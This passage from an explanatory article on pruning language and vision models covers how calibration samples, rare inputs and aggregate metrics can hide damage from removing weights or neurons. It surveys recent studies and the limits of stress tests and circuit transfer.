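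Compression reduced accuracy more on corrupted images. With 90% of weights removed, accuracy fell by about 5% of its original value on ordinary images, 8% on images with altered brightness, and 40% on images with a kind of grainy noise.

These networks lost their weights during training, so, as with recovery training, the results can't show which weights of an existing network were redundant.

### Recent tests on language models

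Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, used a method called Wanda to remove half the weights of Qwen3-8B after training. Wanda scores each weight by its size and the activity that reaches it on a sample of text. The model's accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points on questions in English and by 21.3 on questions in Swahili.

Multiple-choice tests missed much of this damage. Wen and colleagues took the Swahili questions that the original model had answered correctly both in its own words and as multiple choice. On 39% of these, the smaller model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer, compared with 12% in English.

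Some of these failures are only differences in wording. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the original model wrote "Around 1427" and the smaller one "the 15th century", which the automatic marking counted as wrong. Wen and colleagues also shrank the gap between the two models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5 by adding one example question and answer to the prompt.

A component that seems redundant on ordinary text may be essential for rare passages. *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) describes removing 61% of GPT-2 XL's attention heads, chosen because they seemed redundant on Wikipedia text. Perplexity on Wikipedia improved from 10.1 to 9.2, but in one test the model reproduced 315 memorised passages, down from 5,590.

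However, pruning sometimes harms a model's performance less on unfamiliar text than on the kind it was fine-tuned on. *Enabling On-Device Medical AI Assistants via Input-Driven Saliency Adaptation* (2025) reports pruning two versions of Gemma 7B by 50% after fine-tuning each on a different medical dataset. One version's perplexity rose by 61% on its own dataset and 85% on the other. The second version's rose by 53% on its own dataset but by no more than about 16% on the other.

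Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, asked whether a circuit that is enough for one version of a task is enough for another. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the wording, complexity or subject matter. They searched for circuits in GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and tested each circuit on other versions of the same task. Both circuits worked on each other's version in only 43 of 136 pairs. Only one did in 86 pairs, and neither did in 7.

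In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes that hold them, and must name the object in a particular box. One circuit had a faithfulness of 0.93 when the question was about the first object in the list, but only 0.27 when it was about the eighth. Most failures were probably smaller, since Rai and colleagues counted any shortfall larger than chance would explain as a failure. Their circuits also consist of connections between attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so they don't show whether individual neurons transfer to other inputs.

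### How the sample decides which neurons look redundant

Methods for removing neurons usually score each neuron on a small set of texts, called a calibration sample. A neuron with little activity on these texts may be among the first removed, even if it is very active on other texts.

In *GPrune-LLM*, Liu, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ranked feed-forward neurons by an activity-based score. Two samples of the same kind of text gave almost the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.98. The correlation between rankings from Wikipedia articles and *Wall Street Journal* news was only 0.62. Some neurons kept nearly the same rank while others moved a long way, which a larger sample of Wikipedia text would not have revealed.

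The choice of text can determine which abilities a model keeps after pruning. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, removed 60% of the weights of Llama-3.1-8B with SparseGPT, a method that uses a sample of text to choose which weights to remove and to adjust the rest. The table shows how much of its original performance the model kept with different samples of the same size.

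| Calibration text | General | Common sense | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (C4) | 60.7% | 84.4% | 0.4% | 14.5% |
| Mathematics problems (MetaMath) | 46.2% | 81.8% | 19.9% | 52.2% |
| Mixture with extra code | 58.1% | 84.0% | 59.8% | 21.8% |
| Equal mixture | 59.7% | 85.3% | 52.3% | 37.8% |

The choice of calibration text can have little effect on a pruned model's accuracy on common-sense tests but a large effect on its perplexity. *GRASPrune* (2026) reports this pattern in a pruned Llama-2-7B. Across three calibration texts, average accuracy on five tests ranged only from 58.6% to 61.4%, but perplexity on news text ranged from 15 to 48.

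The sample matters less when fewer weights are removed. With 30% removed, the average over the four abilities was 93% with web pages and 98% with the equal mixture. The effect of the sample also depends on the pruning method. With 60% removed, the averages for different samples spanned about 4 points with Wanda, which leaves the surviving weights unchanged, and 19 points with SparseGPT. However, all of Wanda's averages were below 40%, so they had less room to differ.

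Reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer, often include steps that a correct solution doesn't need. If their solutions serve as the calibration sample, neurons that are more active during the needless steps get higher scores. Suppose a neuron's squared activity averages 1 during necessary steps and 4 during needless ones, and the sample contains equal amounts of both. The overall average is 2.5, so a score based on root-mean-square activity is √2.5, or about 1.6, times what it would be without the needless steps. That may be enough to keep the neuron in the network.

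Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models via Long-Short Contrastive Pruning*, tried to correct for this in a DeepSeek reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. They removed 23% of the feed-forward neurons in each layer, at first choosing them only by the usual score. In another version, they also compared each neuron's activity on short and long correct solutions to the same problem, and prioritized removing neurons that were clearly more active on the long ones, unless these seemed important for other reasons. This changed about 5% of the choices of which neurons to remove.

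The effect was small. On grade-school mathematics problems, average reasoning length fell from 799 tokens to 735, with the same accuracy. It fell by 3% on harder MATH-500 problems and hardly changed on competition problems. The original model averaged 386 tokens on the grade-school problems, so most of the extra length caused by pruning remained. Pruning with the calibration sample did keep neurons involved in needless steps, but removing these neurons did not eliminate most of those steps.

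Pruning can do much more damage when the sample used to score neurons leaves out the model's reasoning. Jing and colleagues cite a study of Qwen3-8B in which researchers scored neurons only on the text of the problems. Removing neurons that held 25% of the model's parameters cut accuracy on competition mathematics from 61.4% to 2.2%. When the researchers instead scored neurons on the model's own answers, and gave more weight to the parts that pruning damaged most, accuracy was 25.7%.

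### The arithmetic of rare inputs

Even a sample of the right kind of text can miss a neuron's purpose. Suppose a neuron is needed on one input in 100,000. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 inputs contains none of these is

(1 − 1/100,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.90.

If a simplification fails on one input in 100,000, a random sample must contain about 300,000 inputs to reduce the chance of missing every failure to 5%. If the inputs are tokens and the failures come in groups of ten within the same document, a sample of 10,000 consecutive tokens misses them all about 99% of the time.

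Even if a larger sample includes the rare inputs, the average may not show the damage. If removing the neuron raises the loss by 5 on one token in 100,000 and changes nothing else, the average loss rises by 0.00005, and a perplexity of 10 becomes 10.0005. Yet on those inputs the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 150, for example from 75% to 0.5%. In a service that processes a billion tokens a day, this would happen about 10,000 times a day.

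In practice, removing the neuron would also change the loss slightly on other inputs. If these changes averaged zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, it would take about 16 million inputs for the rise of 0.00005 to be twice its standard error.

Removing many neurons at once makes the damage easier to see. Suppose an engineer removes 1,000 neurons, each needed on a different 1 in 100,000 inputs. In a sample of 10,000 inputs, about 905 of these neurons would seem unnecessary when tested individually. Together, the 1,000 neurons are needed on about 1% of inputs, so removing them all raises the average loss by 0.05 and perplexity by about 5%. A joint test on the same sample could reveal the damage but not which neurons caused it.

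Nobody knows how many neurons serve only rare inputs, but there are many such inputs. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) point out in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that most knowledge in web text appears infrequently, and that common evaluation methods hide failures on this rare knowledge.

### Better tests and their limits

Engineers can look for rare failures with a stress set, a collection of inputs chosen because they are unusual or difficult. For a single neuron, they could run the original model on a very large body of text, record where the neuron's activity differs most from its replacement's, and measure the change in output only there. In 100 million tokens, the neuron in the example above would be needed about 1,000 times. This method works only if the text contains the relevant cases. A simplification that passes one stress test may also fail another, as happened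 with the simplified attention that failed only on deeper nesting.

Another approach is to divide the inputs into groups, such as languages or subjects, and report the error in the worst group instead of the average. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the ability that declined most kept 0.4% of its original performance with web pages, 19.9% with mathematics problems, 21.8% with extra code and 37.8% with the equal mixture. But someone has to choose the groups in advance, and a large group's average can still hide a rare failure.

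Smaller groups make the measurement noisier. Suppose a classifier has 1,000 classes with 50 test images each, and compression switches 10% of the answers between right and wrong, equally often in each direction. Chance alone would then make the worst class appear to lose about 14 percentage points in accuracy. Hooker and colleagues could separate real losses from this noise partly because they trained 30 networks for each condition.

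A broader calibration sample may prevent some failures, but it isn't a reliable fix. When Liu and colleagues used both Wikipedia and news text to score the neurons of Llama-2-7B, and kept half of the model, perplexity on news improved from 154 to 114, but average accuracy on seven other tests fell from 45.7% to 42.0%. The original model scored 62.9% and guessing would score about 36%, so both smaller versions had lost most of the original's advantage over guessing.

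A mixed sample can also mislead someone trying to explain a network, because a circuit found on it may combine two mechanisms that look like one if only faithfulness is measured. Rai and colleagues searched for a single circuit on an equal mixture of addition problems and the box task. The circuit they found had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, although circuits for either task alone failed on the other. It worked on both tasks because it combined two mechanisms, and most of its connections each belonged to only one of the two single-task circuits.

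Engineers can also state the range of inputs on which a simplification holds and use the original network outside it. TARDIS does this for individual neurons by recomputing those whose pre-activations fall outside the range covered by their linear approximations. Checking each neuron's range separately can still miss new combinations of values. Suppose ReLU(x₁) and ReLU(x₂) are always equal in the sample, with values between 0 and 1, so one is used to replace the other. If a new input has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, both values are within their usual ranges, but the replacement is wrong by 1. Formal verification can rule out such errors over a whole range of inputs, but only for small networks or very narrow ranges.

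*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) proposes a way to predict whether a model will answer an unfamiliar input correctly. The method finds internal features that contribute to the model's answers on familiar inputs, then checks whether the model uses the same mechanism on the unfamiliar input. This check could help someone decide when to trust an explanation, but it requires running the original model, so it wouldn't make the network any smaller.
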